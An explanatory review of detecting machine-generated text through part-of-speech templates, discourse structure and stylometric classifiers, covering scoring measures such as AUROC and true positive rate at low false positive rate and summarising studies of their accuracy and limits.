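# Detecting Machine-Generated Text from Discourse Structure and Part-of-Speech Patterns, and the Limits of These Detectors

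## What these detectors look at and how they are scored

A detector of machine-generated text is a program that estimates whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote a piece of text. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and people use it to write. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) mention several reasons for detection, including student plagiarism, fake product reviews, misinformation on social media and the need to filter training data for new models. Most detectors use the words of a text, or how probable those words are. Structural detectors use features of how the text is built, such as the order of its grammatical classes, the relations between its clauses or the sequence of events in its plot.

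### One passage at three levels

Take two invented sentences from a local news item:

> The council closed the old bridge because heavy trucks had cracked its deck. Drivers now use a narrow road, but the new bridge opens in May.

At the word level, this is a sequence of 26 words in which "bridge" occurs twice. A detector at this level might count particular words or measure how predictable each word is from the words before it.

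At the level of grammar, a program called a tagger replaces each word with a part-of-speech (POS) tag, a label for its grammatical class:

> DT NN VBD DT JJ NN IN JJ NNS VBD VBN PRP$ NN. NNS RB VBP DT JJ NN, CC DT JJ NN VBZ IN NNP.

DT stands for determiner, JJ for adjective and NN for singular noun; tags that begin with VB are verb forms. Replacing the words with tags removes the subject matter but reveals a repeated pattern. The sequence DT JJ NN occurs three times, as "the old bridge", "a narrow road" and "the new bridge". A tag sequence that occurs at least a set number of times in a body of text is called a POS template.

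The third level, discourse structure, consists of the relations between clauses. It is usually analysed with Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which represents a text as a tree. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Threads of Subtlety*. A parser cuts the text into elementary discourse units (EDUs), which are usually clauses or phrases. The passage above has four, one for each clause. The parser then joins neighbouring units with named relations. Cause joins "because heavy trucks had cracked its deck" to the closing of the bridge. The closure is the nucleus, or main idea, and the reason is the satellite, or supporting detail. Contrast joins the narrow road to the new bridge, and both are nuclei. One more relation joins the two sentences into a single tree. This is perhaps Elaboration, since the second sentence adds detail about the closure, but a reader could also defend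 Cause, because the closure sent the drivers elsewhere. Kim and colleagues list such ambiguity and the errors of automatic parsers among the limits of their method.

### The detectors that structure has to beat

Papers on structural detectors usually compare them with two other families. One scores how predictable a text is to a language model. For every position in a text, an LLM gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the word "President" comes first, and the model gives 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald". LLMs tend to choose probable tokens when they write, and people do so less consistently. Fast-DetectGPT, the method of Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, turns this into a score by comparing the tokens in the text with alternatives that a model might have put in the same places:

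score = (log-probability of the actual text − average log-probability of the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives

In their tests machine text scored around 3 and human text close to 0.

An odd subject makes any text less predictable, and Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, adjusts for this. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result was less predictable to their scoring model than the average human text, so a test of predictability alone would have labeled it human. Binoculars divides the text's log-perplexity (the average surprise per token) by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising a second model's predictions for the same text are to the first model. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well under the 0.901 threshold below which Binoculars labels a text as machine-generated. Neither method needs examples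 of machine text for training. *SPADE* (November 2026), a detection paper, still uses both as baselines and runs each with the Falcon pair of scoring models from the original Binoculars and with two newer pairs.

The other family consists of fine-tuned classifiers. A developer takes an existing language model such as RoBERTa, or Longformer for longer documents, and trains it further on texts labelled "human" or "machine". The classifier learns its cues from these texts, so nobody has to specify them. According to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026), such classifiers do exceptionally well when the test texts closely resemble the training texts. But Bao and colleagues found that RoBERTa detectors OpenAI had built to recognise its early model GPT-2 were barely better than guessing on text from GPT-4.

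### Why researchers turned to structure

The surface cues in a text vary between models and change with even light editing. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, cites a study of Japanese texts in which OpenAI's o1 wrote in a style measurably closer to human writing than the earlier GPT-4o did. A detector tuned to one model may therefore work less well on the next. As for editing, rewriting the first sentence about the bridge as "The town shut the ancient crossing since big lorries had damaged its surface" changes nearly every content word but leaves the sequence of part-of-speech tags identical. A heavier rewrite, such as "Heavy trucks had cracked the deck of the old bridge, so the council closed it," changes the tags too, but the damage is still the cause of the closure.

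The structural approach rests on the intuition that the further a feature is from word choice, the more editing it should survive. POS tags fall in the middle of this range, and Kim and colleagues count them among the surface features that earlier detectors relied on. They expected sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing to disturb the lower branches of a text's discourse tree but leave the upper ones largely intact. They also argued that people plan a text in a hierarchy, whereas an LLM produces one token after another without explicitly modelling such a plan. They allow, however, that a model may capture some of the hierarchy internally. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) is more cautious, calling surface signals fragile and rhetorical structure "a deeper and possibly more robust signal".

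Another attraction of these detectors was that their results could be explained. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) points out that methods based on predictability do not reveal which properties of a text distinguish it from human writing. A count of templates or relations does, at least in principle, so a person accused because of a detector's result can dispute something specific.

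Researchers were using grammar to identify machine-generated text before LLMs existed. In *A machine learning approach to the automatic evaluation of machine translation*, Corston-Oliver, Gamon and Brockett (2001) wanted a cheap way to measure the fluency of Microsoft's translation system. They collected English sentences from software manuals and help pages, half of them human reference sentences and half machine translations from Spanish, and extracted 46 features from each. Many of these features described syntactic branching, or whether words and phrases come before or after the word they modify. English speakers readily say "the bridge deck", while the translation system tended to produce forms like "the deck of the bridge".

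Corston-Oliver and colleagues trained decision trees, which sort cases through a chain of simple tests, on 180,000 sentences and evaluated them on another 20,000. Guessing would have been right half the time. Trees with only perplexity features reached 74.73% accuracy, trees with only linguistic features 76.51%, and trees with both 82.89%, so the linguistic features carried information that perplexity missed. The researchers expected accuracy to fall over time and would have welcomed this, since it would mean better translations. For anyone building a detector today, such a fall is a problem. The accuracy of a detector with fixed features measures how far current models still are from human writing in those respects, and developers of new models may close that gap without trying to.

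### Different questions for a detector

The most common question is whether a human or a machine wrote a text, but a forensic investigator might ask which model wrote it. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that posed both questions, using New York Times articles and machine-written counterparts from six models of the 2024 generation. The winning team scored 1.0000 on human or machine and 0.9531 on naming the model. The gap was much wider for the team that placed fifth on both tasks, which scored 0.9941 and 0.6270.

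A student may write an essay and have an LLM improve the wording, or take an essay from an LLM and disguise it by hand. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separate the origin of the content from the origin of the wording for this reason, and Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, sort texts into four classes by creator and editor. A yes-or-no detector has to label every such mixed text as either human or machine-written. Where to draw the line is a policy decision that also affects the choice of score. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends minimizing false accusations when the aim is to find any AI involvement, and using broader measures of accuracy when the aim is to find texts that are mostly machine-written.

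Finally, a detector may judge one document or a whole collection, and a feature that works well for a collection can be nearly useless for a single document. Suppose a template occurs in 60% of a model's texts and 50% of human texts. Finding it in one essay is very little evidence that the model wrote it. In a batch of 1,000 texts, however, the expected count is 600 if the model wrote them and 500 if humans did, and chance would rarely move either count by more than about 30. Corston-Oliver and colleagues already made this distinction between rating a translation system as a whole and judging its individual sentences.

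### How to read the scores

Most detectors produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which that number becomes a flag. Imagine a detector that gives each text a score from 1 to 5, with 5 the most machine-like, and a test on 100 machine texts and 100 human ones:

| Score | Machine texts | Human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 |

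If the user flags every text that scores 4 or more, the detector catches 90 machine texts and wrongly flags 6 human ones. If the user flags only texts that score 5, the counts are 10 and 1. The standard measures follow directly:

| Measure | What it is | Flag at 4 or more | Flag at 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | Flagged human texts ÷ all human texts | 6% | 1% |
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | Flagged machine texts ÷ all machine texts | 90% | 10% |
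| Precision | Flagged machine texts ÷ all flagged texts | 94% | 91% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.92 | 0.18 |

Precision depends on both the detector and the mix of texts, and it would be far lower if machine texts were rare. F1 measures performance on one class, here the machine texts. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Roy and colleagues used macro-F1 for identifying which model wrote a text, and weighted F1, in which larger classes count for more, for distinguishing human from machine texts.

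AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The example contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs, and the machine text scores higher in the equivalent of 9,519 of them, so the AUROC is 0.95. "TPR at 1% FPR" is the share of machine texts that the detector catches when the threshold allows one false accusation per hundred human texts. In the example, this share is 10%.

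So the same detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and misses nine machine texts out of ten at a strict threshold. Each of the 100 human texts takes part in only 1% of the pairs, so one that outscores every machine text lowers the AUROC by at most 0.01. If two human texts do this and the other 98 score below every machine text, the AUROC is still 0.98. But any threshold low enough to catch a machine text also flags both of those human texts, so TPR at 1% FPR is zero. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) criticizes AUROC for giving equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates that no real user would accept. It proposes a weighted version in which the weight has halved by the time the FPR reaches 5%.

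Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at a low FPR. Li and colleagues tested DeTeCtive on their four classes. Its AUROC averaged 0.957, but at 1% FPR it identified none of the purely machine-written texts or the LLM-polished human texts. Hans and colleagues found that cross-perplexity alone reached an AUROC of 0.93 on student essays but caught only 38% of the machine-written ones at 1% FPR.

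A low catch rate can also have a less serious cause, a badly placed threshold. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a RoBERTa detector that caught only 48.0% of machine texts in an unfamiliar, short form of writing, although its AUROC there was 0.995. The detector ranked the texts almost perfectly, but the default threshold of 0.5 was in the wrong place. Moving the threshold fixes this problem, whereas no threshold would have helped DeTeCtive at 1% FPR.

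TPR at a low FPR is therefore more informative for a decision about a single person, if the test included enough human texts. With only 100, an FPR of 1% is a single essay, so one unusual writer can change the result. Hans and colleagues report results at an FPR of 0.01%, or one false flag in 10,000 human texts, which they say is the lowest rate they had the computing power to test properly.

On this stricter measure, the predictability methods are still hard to beat for plain machine text. Perrone and Romano found in July 2026 that, at 1% FPR, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of it and Binoculars 93.5%, while the RoBERTa classifier they tested caught less than 3%. The texts came from four small open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use.

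## Counting part-of-speech templates in a body of text

A short sequence such as DT JJ NN recurs in almost any English text. Longer sequences are rarer, and people and LLMs may differ in how often they repeat the same ones. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for counting them, meant to catch repetition that a search for repeated wording would miss. For example, the phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the sequence DT JJ NN IN DT JJ NN, where IN marks a preposition.

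### From tags to templates

The procedure starts from a body of text from one source, for instance 500 summaries by the same model. It has four steps:

1. A tagger labels every word and punctuation mark. Shaib and colleagues used the tagger in spaCy, a free language-processing library.
2. A program moves through the tags one position at a time and counts every sequence of a fixed length, from four to eight tags.
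3. It keeps the 100 most frequent sequences of that length as templates. In the film-review data, the rarest template on the list occurred four times.
4. It matches the templates back to the text, so that a reader can see the words behind each one.

The study included OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. Of 500 film review summaries the model wrote, 103 contained the sequence VBZ DT JJ CC JJ NN, a verb followed by a noun phrase with two adjectives joined by a conjunction, as in "creates a unique and intense viewing experience".

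Each source gets its own list of 100 templates, so the counts measure how repetitive the source is, not how closely it resembles a known model.

### Three measures of repetition

Shaib and colleagues turned the tags and templates into three numbers:

POS compression ratio (CR-POS) = size of the tag sequence ÷ size of the same sequence after compression

template rate = number of texts with at least one template ÷ number of texts

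templates per token = average number of templates per text ÷ average number of words per text

Suppose a collection has three summaries of 25 words each. Its only template occurs twice in the first, once in the second and never in the third. Two of the three texts contain the template, so the template rate is 67%. The average text has one template occurrence and 25 words, which gives 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04 templates per token.

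CR-POS measures repetition without a list of templates. The program joins all the tags into one long sequence and compresses it with gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence. If the 75 tags take up 250 bytes and gzip reduces them to 100, the ratio is 2.5. A higher ratio means more repetition. Real collections contain far more repeats than this toy one, and the summaries in the 2024 study had ratios between 5 and 8.

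### Film, news and medicine

For the main comparison, Shaib and colleagues randomly sampled 500 examples from each of three datasets, which contained film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and medical evidence from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. Nine models summarized the material, always choosing the most probable next token. The prompt was "Write a short summary", or "Write a meta-analysis" for the medical texts. The human-written summaries included in each dataset served as the baseline.

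The headline result comes from the film reviews. About 95% of the models' summaries contained a six-tag template, against 46.4% of the human ones. The other measures and genres give a less even picture:

| Texts | Average words | Template rate | Templates per token | CR-POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film: human summaries | 25 | 46.4% | 0.040 | 5.31 |
| Film: original reviews | 668 | 29.3% | 0.001 | 5.82 |
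| Film: GPT-4o | 204 | 98.2% | 0.041 | 6.11 |
| Film: range of all nine models | 93–204 | 89.2–99.6% | 0.041–0.151 | 6.11–6.87 |
| News: human summaries | 58 | 36.0% | 0.013 | 5.33 |
| News: original articles | 515 | 98.4% | 0.020 | 5.54 |
| News: GPT-4o | 168 | 91.0% | 0.026 | 5.71 |
| News: range of all nine models | 133–177 | 83.2–97.4% | 0.024–0.042 | 5.59–6.65 |
| Medicine: human summaries | 74 | 83.3% | 0.049 | 5.63 |
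| Medicine: original documents | 1,555 | 98.5% | 0.021 | 5.96 |
| Medicine: GPT-4o | 561 | 95.7% | 0.011 | 6.12 |
| Medicine: range of all nine models | 70–561 | 67.0–99.7% | 0.011–0.052 | 6.10–7.82 |

### Length and genre

The human film summaries averaged 25 words and GPT-4o's averaged 204. A six-tag sequence can start at 20 positions in a 25-word text and at 199 in a 204-word text, so the longer text has about ten times as many chances to contain a template. Per token, the template rates are nearly the same, at 0.041 for GPT-4o and 0.040 for the human summaries.

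If 46.4% of 25-word human summaries contain a template, and each 25-word stretch is independent of the next, then roughly 99% of human texts as long as GPT-4o's would contain one. GPT-4o's actual rate was 98.2%.

The original film reviews do not fit this calculation. They are also human-written and average 668 words, yet only 29.3% of them contain a template. Shaib and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps texts that draw on many critics share fewer patterns than short summaries do.

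Dividing by length does not make the comparison entirely fair either. The 500 human film summaries contain only about 12,500 words, so their 100 templates occurred roughly five times each. GPT-4o wrote about 100,000 words, and its templates occurred about 40 times each. A list from a small collection will include more sequences that recurred by chance, which inflates the human figure. A fairer test would cut all the texts to the same length and compare the same total number of words.

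Some models repeat themselves more than length can explain. On film reviews, Llama-3-70B scored 0.151 templates per token and Llama-2-70B scored 0.123, at least three times the human figure. On news, all nine models scored at least about twice as high as the human summaries. The same rough calculation would predict a template rate of about 73% for human news summaries as long as GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o reached 91%. However, journalists' full news articles scored 0.020 per token, not far below the least repetitive model's 0.024, so some of the gap on news may reflect how people write very short summaries.

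The result reverses on medicine, where the human summaries scored 0.049 templates per token, higher than seven of the nine models and over four times GPT-4o's score. Cochrane has guidelines for writing these reviews, and many of the human examples open with a variant of "There is insufficient evidence to support". Human writing that follows a strict format will look repetitive on any measure of this kind, presumably including lab reports, legal notices and match reports.

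CR-POS is the only measure on which all nine models scored higher than both the human summaries and the original texts in all three genres. The smallest gap, between one model and the original news articles, was only 0.05. The consistent CR-POS result is still better evidence for the general claim than the 95% figure.

### Settings and prompts

Raising a model's temperature makes its word choice more varied by giving less probable tokens a better chance. Shaib and colleagues tested whether it also makes the grammar more varied. They ran OLMo-7B on the film reviews at temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95, and varied a related setting that limits the choice to the most probable tokens. The template rate stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%, and templates per token between 0.039 and 0.043.

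The type of task mattered more. When OLMo wrote freely, without instructions, its template rate was between 71% and 77% under the same settings, even though these texts were more than twice as long as the summaries. When the model always chose the most probable token, free writing gave a CR-POS of 702.8, presumably because the model repeatedly produced the same text from the same starting point.

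Changing the prompt had only a small effect on the template rate of the summaries. Shaib and colleagues tried seven prompts on the film reviews, and each model's highest and lowest rates differed by 3 to 9 percentage points. Adding "and be creative" to the request for a short summary changed no model's rate by more than 3 points, and for some models the rate rose. Within the Llama-2 family, the largest model had the most templates per token on film reviews.

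This stability helps with identifying machine text, because a writer who only adjusts the settings or asks the model to be creative will probably leave most of the templates in place. The experiments did not test rewriting the output or training the model on a different style.

### Where templates come from

Because OLMo's training data is public, Shaib and colleagues could search it for the templates found in the model's output. They took a random sample of 10 billion tokens from the pre-training data, tagged it and listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences. About 75% of the templates in OLMo's output occurred in the training sample, compared with 34% of random sequences that were not templates. The templates were also far more common there, with a median frequency rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the random sequences. The abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the lower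 figure as a share of human-written text. The experiment in the body of the paper used random sequences, so it does not show that people avoid these patterns.

OLMo learned the templates long before anyone fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Its developers saved copies of the model during training, and Shaib and colleagues measured how predictable the words matching the templates were to each copy. For the first copy, saved after 4 billion tokens, the average perplexity was about 200 for templates and 500 for other sequences.

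A model can also reproduce the grammar of a specific training passage without its exact words. Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the beginnings of passages that occur many times in its training data and compared its continuations with the originals. OLMo reproduced 5.3% of the originals word for word, and 6.4% when only the sequence of part-of-speech tags had to match. In one of the additional matches, OLMo replaced "account owner" with "account proprietor".

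Since people wrote much of the training data, most of OLMo's templates are probably common in human writing too. How often a model uses these templates may distinguish its text from human writing.

Models may also associate particular templates with particular subjects. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, with a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, but only 40% to 51% when the same fact appeared in a pattern from another subject. The dataset was artificial, but if ordinary training has a similar effect, the templates in a model's film summaries may be a poor guide to those in its medical summaries.

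### Measurements since 2024

The models in the 2024 study are now old. Later papers have measured related kinds of repetition, in a few cases on models from 2025 and 2026, but they differ in what they count.

The most direct support comes from analysing grammar in more detail than simple tags allow. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) used a detailed hand-built grammar of English to analyse opening paragraphs from the New York Times and LLM versions of the same paragraphs. The journalists used a wider variety of constructions than any of the models. The newer models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, varied less than the models from 2023. They used constructions such as "killing all on board" at the end of a sentence more often, while the journalists used more proper names and measurements. But the older models were base models, which only continue a text,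 and the newer ones had been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a model's age from that of its training.

In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) largely avoided the problem of document length by measuring individual sentences. They gave Llama and Mistral models the beginnings of Wikipedia and news articles, or the title of a question from a Reddit-style forum, and let them write the rest. On four measures of sentence structure, such as the depth of the grammatical tree, the machine sentences nearly always varied less than the human ones. The averages were often close, but the models mostly lacked the unusual sentences at the extremes, a difference that shows up only across many sentences.

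*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared 8 million tokens of machine text with 8 million tokens of human text and found that the machine text also repeated exact phrases more often. The ratio of distinct four-word sequences to all four-word sequences was 0.69 for the machine text and 0.89 for the human text. "One of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text. Using equal amounts of text avoids the imbalance in the film summaries, but the machine text came from a limited set of prompts, and similar prompts could account for some of the repeated phrases.

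Compression has given contradictory results. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) measured ordinary text instead of tags and found that LLM text compressed more than human text, with the difference growing after about 20 sentences. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found machine text 8.5% less compressible. Both papers divide the compressed size by the original size, so a lower ratio means more repetition, the reverse of CR-POS. For tags, *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) reports "relatively high" compression ratios for human writing. If a high ratio there means more repetition, as in the 2024 study, this contradicts that study's most consistent result. Anyone relying on compression should check the direction of the ratio and test it on texts of the relevant genre and length.

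The names of the template measures also vary. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) kept the original definitions and compared two sets of machine-written children's stories. TinyStories had a template rate of 100% and 0.026 templates per token, while SimpleStories had 88.9% and 0.016. Template use can therefore differ substantially between two machine sources.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, applied the measures to individual stories instead. Their template rate is the share of a story's tokens that fall inside a template, and their templates per token is the average number of templates covering each token. For a 75-word story with three non-overlapping six-tag templates, both equal 18 ÷ 75 = 0.24, whereas the original definition of templates per token gives 3 ÷ 75 =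 0.04.

Tutone and colleagues studied 100 stories by people and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They report how the measures relate to readers' ratings, not how often each group used templates, so their results do not show whether these models still use templates more often than people do. The correlations with ratings were weak, and the strongest positive one was 0.29, between CR-POS and how elaborate readers found the stories.

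Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared answers from 15 open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of content and form. Over time, a model's answers to the same prompt became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Newer models may therefore be easier to recognise from a large sample of their own output, but a profile of one model may be less useful for detecting another. The overall mix of word classes was fairly similar across models, while their standard openings and closings differed much more. The study did not include human texts, so a model that repeats itself more may or may not have moved further from human writing.

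### Evidence about a collection

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues present their method as a way to describe repetition and do not claim that templates can detect machine-generated text. They note that the method needs an entire corpus that represents the source. Northeastern University's own coverage, *How can you tell if text is AI generated?*, has a bolder headline that announces "a new method", but it later reports Shaib's caution that the research is not about creating a foolproof test. Shaib also says in the article that templates help to explain why some texts seem off, "especially when we see a lot of them in a row".

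Readers also don't equate repetitive grammar with machine authorship. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts what makes a text "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI writing. Only two mentioned a templated structure. When the researchers tried to predict which texts professional editors would call slop, grammatical features did better than vocabulary features, but the AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.68. They also note that human writing can read as slop.

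To use template counts as evidence, an investigator would need a collection of suspect texts and a collection of similar length and genre that people certainly wrote. The investigator might be able to build the suspect collection by pooling posts from a single campaign. A teacher with one 500-word essay has fewer than 500 six-tag sequences to work with, and many of them will occur only once. Judging that essay by its grammar requires a classifier that has already learned which tag counts matter from many labelled texts.

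## Classifying a single document by its grammar

A stylometric classifier relies on measurable traits of style. These include part-of-speech patterns and, in most systems, function words (such as "the", "of" and "because"), punctuation and some vocabulary.

### From counts to a verdict

A program first tags the text and usually parses it, which means working out which word depends on which. It then counts the tags and the sequences they form. The words "the old bridge because" have the tags DT JJ NN IN, which give four single tags, three pairs, two sequences of three and one sequence of four. Parsing also lets the program count larger structures, such as the present participial clause in "The council closed the old bridge, forcing drivers onto a narrow road." The program divides each count by the length of the text so that long and short texts are comparable.

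*StylOch at PAN* (Ochab, Matias and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of features. The 4,594 features are counts of sequences of one to four POS tags, sequences of one to three dictionary forms of words, pairs of grammatically linked words, and details such as tense and number.

Their classifier uses gradient-boosted trees. Training starts with a small decision tree that separates human from machine texts imperfectly. The program adds another tree to correct the remaining errors and repeats this many times. For a new text, each tree contributes a positive or negative number, and the total gives a probability:

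probability of machine authorship = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total)

Here is an example for a 500-word essay, with only four trees that ask one question each. All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | Count | Per 1,000 words | Question | If yes | If no | This essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 4 | 8 | More than 5? | +1.2 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Nominalisations ("closure" for "close") | 14 | 28 | More than 25? | +0.7 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
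| Pronouns | 20 | 40 | Fewer than 50? | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Tag sequence JJ NN CC NN | 3 | 6 | More than 7? | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The total is 2.0, which gives a probability of 88%. The classifier would flag the essay at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. If the writer rephrased two of the four participial clauses, the total would fall to 0 and the probability to 50%. Real classifiers have many more trees, so they are less sensitive to a single feature. The largest that Ochab and colleagues trained has 1,500 trees.

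Researchers often compute SHAP values to find out which features led to a classification. A SHAP value is how much a feature moves one text's score away from the average score. If the answer to the question about participial clauses is yes for half of the training texts, the average contribution is (1.2 − 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.2. The SHAP value for this essay is therefore 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, which is the largest of the four if the answers to the other questions are also evenly split.

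### The forms that models overuse

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured which grammatical forms differ between people and models. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which included academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. They gave six models the first passage, asked each to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second human passage. After removing refusals and other unusable answers, they had output from all six models for 8,290 of the texts.

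Researchers counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had compiled to describe how kinds of writing and speech differ. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors, "that" clauses as subjects 2.6 times as often and nominalisations 2.1 times as often. It used the passive voice without a named agent, as in "the bridge was closed", about half as often. Some differences depended on the model. Both GPT-4o models joined clauses with conjunctions less often than people did, while all the Llama 3 models did so more often.

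The study included base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, the latter trained further by Meta to follow requests. The base models used most forms at close to human rates, but the instruction-tuned models did not. The further training therefore seems to produce much of the recognisable style, at least in Llama. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o for comparison. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

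Reinhart and colleagues then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to identify whether each text came from a person or from one of the six models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven sources, and mostly confused two sizes of the same model. It mistook 4.2% of the machine texts for human ones and 9.8% of the human texts for machine ones. An error rate of 9.8% on human texts would be far too high to justify accusing anyone, and the researchers say that they do not intend to police students' writing.

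Classifiers trained to separate human writing from one particular model's were typically 93% to 98% accurate, even on a second collection of texts in similar genres. Accuracy dropped sharply on scientific abstracts, some of them written by GPT-3.5, where classifiers trained on text from the Llama base models did no better than guessing.

Other studies describe an impersonal machine style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found about 50% fewer pronouns in essays written with LLMs than in those written without them. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) associates first-person pronouns, contractions and words such as "well" and "anyway" with student reports from before LLMs. But these forms are also more common in novice than in expert writing, so a classifier trained on student reports may misclassify a professional's report as machine-written.

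Grammar may not be the strongest stylistic cue. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* tested 14 features on eight models and five kinds of text. Vocabulary variety and the evenness of word frequencies were the most consistently useful features. Parse-tree depth, the only feature the study classes as syntactic, contributed little. Accuracy exceeded 90% in every condition except the texts by GPT-OSS 120B, where it was 79%.

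### Results on short texts

In *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025) used the openings of Wikipedia articles on 2,424 subjects as their human texts. They gave six models only the name of each subject and asked for a ten-sentence description. The human texts averaged 243 tokens, and the models' averages ranged from 144 to 249.

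They compared a ready-made list of 195 named features, such as comparative adjectives and types of pronoun, with a set of 3,000 frequencies of words, POS sequences and other grammatical patterns. The table shows how accurately the classifiers separated each model's texts from Wikipedia. The last column gives the share of a model's texts that the frequency-based classifier caught when it was trained without texts from that model.

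| Model | One decision tree | Boosted trees, named features | Boosted trees, frequencies | Caught when new to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 97% | 99% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 94% | 98% | 88.2% |
| Llama 2 | 96% | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 94.1% |
| Orca | 96% | 99% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Falcon | 93% | 98% | 100% | 99.7% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector, did about as well on a sample of 100 texts per source. It caught 93% to 100% of each model's texts and flagged no human ones.

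Przystalski and colleagues also ran the machine texts through two paraphrasing programs, and their classifier still caught at least 98.8% of them. However, both programs are language models that may add patterns of their own. The test included no human texts, so it does not show whether the classifier would also flag human writing that had been paraphrased the same way.

Similar methods work in Japanese. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 comments that people had sent to government consultations with 50 generated by each of seven systems, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini. The human comments averaged 661 characters, and the systems' averages ranged from 711 to 1,137. The features were function words, pairs of POS tags, and phrase patterns in which tags replace the content words but the function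 words remain.

A random forest using all three types of features was 99.8% accurate. It caught all 350 machine texts and wrongly flagged one of the 100 human ones. With so few human texts, the real false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The prompts were also simple, giving only a role and a title. In earlier work by the same group, adding one example to the prompt reduced accuracy to about 90%.

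People did much worse than the classifier. Zaitsu and colleagues showed 403 people one comment from each source, and 59% thought o1's comment was human, while only 45% thought the real human comment was. Mikros cites this Japanese study as evidence that o1's style is more human, but the study's measurements do not support that claim overall. On the classifier's combined features, both models' texts were on average equally far from the human texts. The o1 texts were slightly closer on phrase patterns and slightly further away on function words and POS pairs.

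### What else the classifier may have learned

Accuracy this high can also mean that the human and machine texts differ in some way unrelated to authorship, a problem known in machine learning as data leakage. In the Wikipedia study, for example, Llama 2's texts had stray double spaces, which the tagger labelled as separate tokens. The researchers removed all 83 features that involved these spaces from the tests with two sources, but kept them in a test with all seven.

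Without the spaces, the classifier told Llama 2 from Orca with 79% accuracy. With them, it had to choose among seven sources, which should be harder than choosing between two, but it recognised 96% of Llama 2's texts and mistook only 1% for Orca's. The spaces probably explain much of the improvement. They may come from the software that ran the model, and anyone could easily delete them.

Preparing the human texts can leave traces too. Przystalski and colleagues left punctuation out of their frequency features because it tended to reflect how they had cleaned the Wikipedia articles. About 1,500 of the 2,548 subjects they first collected came from a snapshot of Simple English Wikipedia, whose editors deliberately write in plain language. The prompts did not ask the models for simple English, so some of the measured difference may be between simple and ordinary English.

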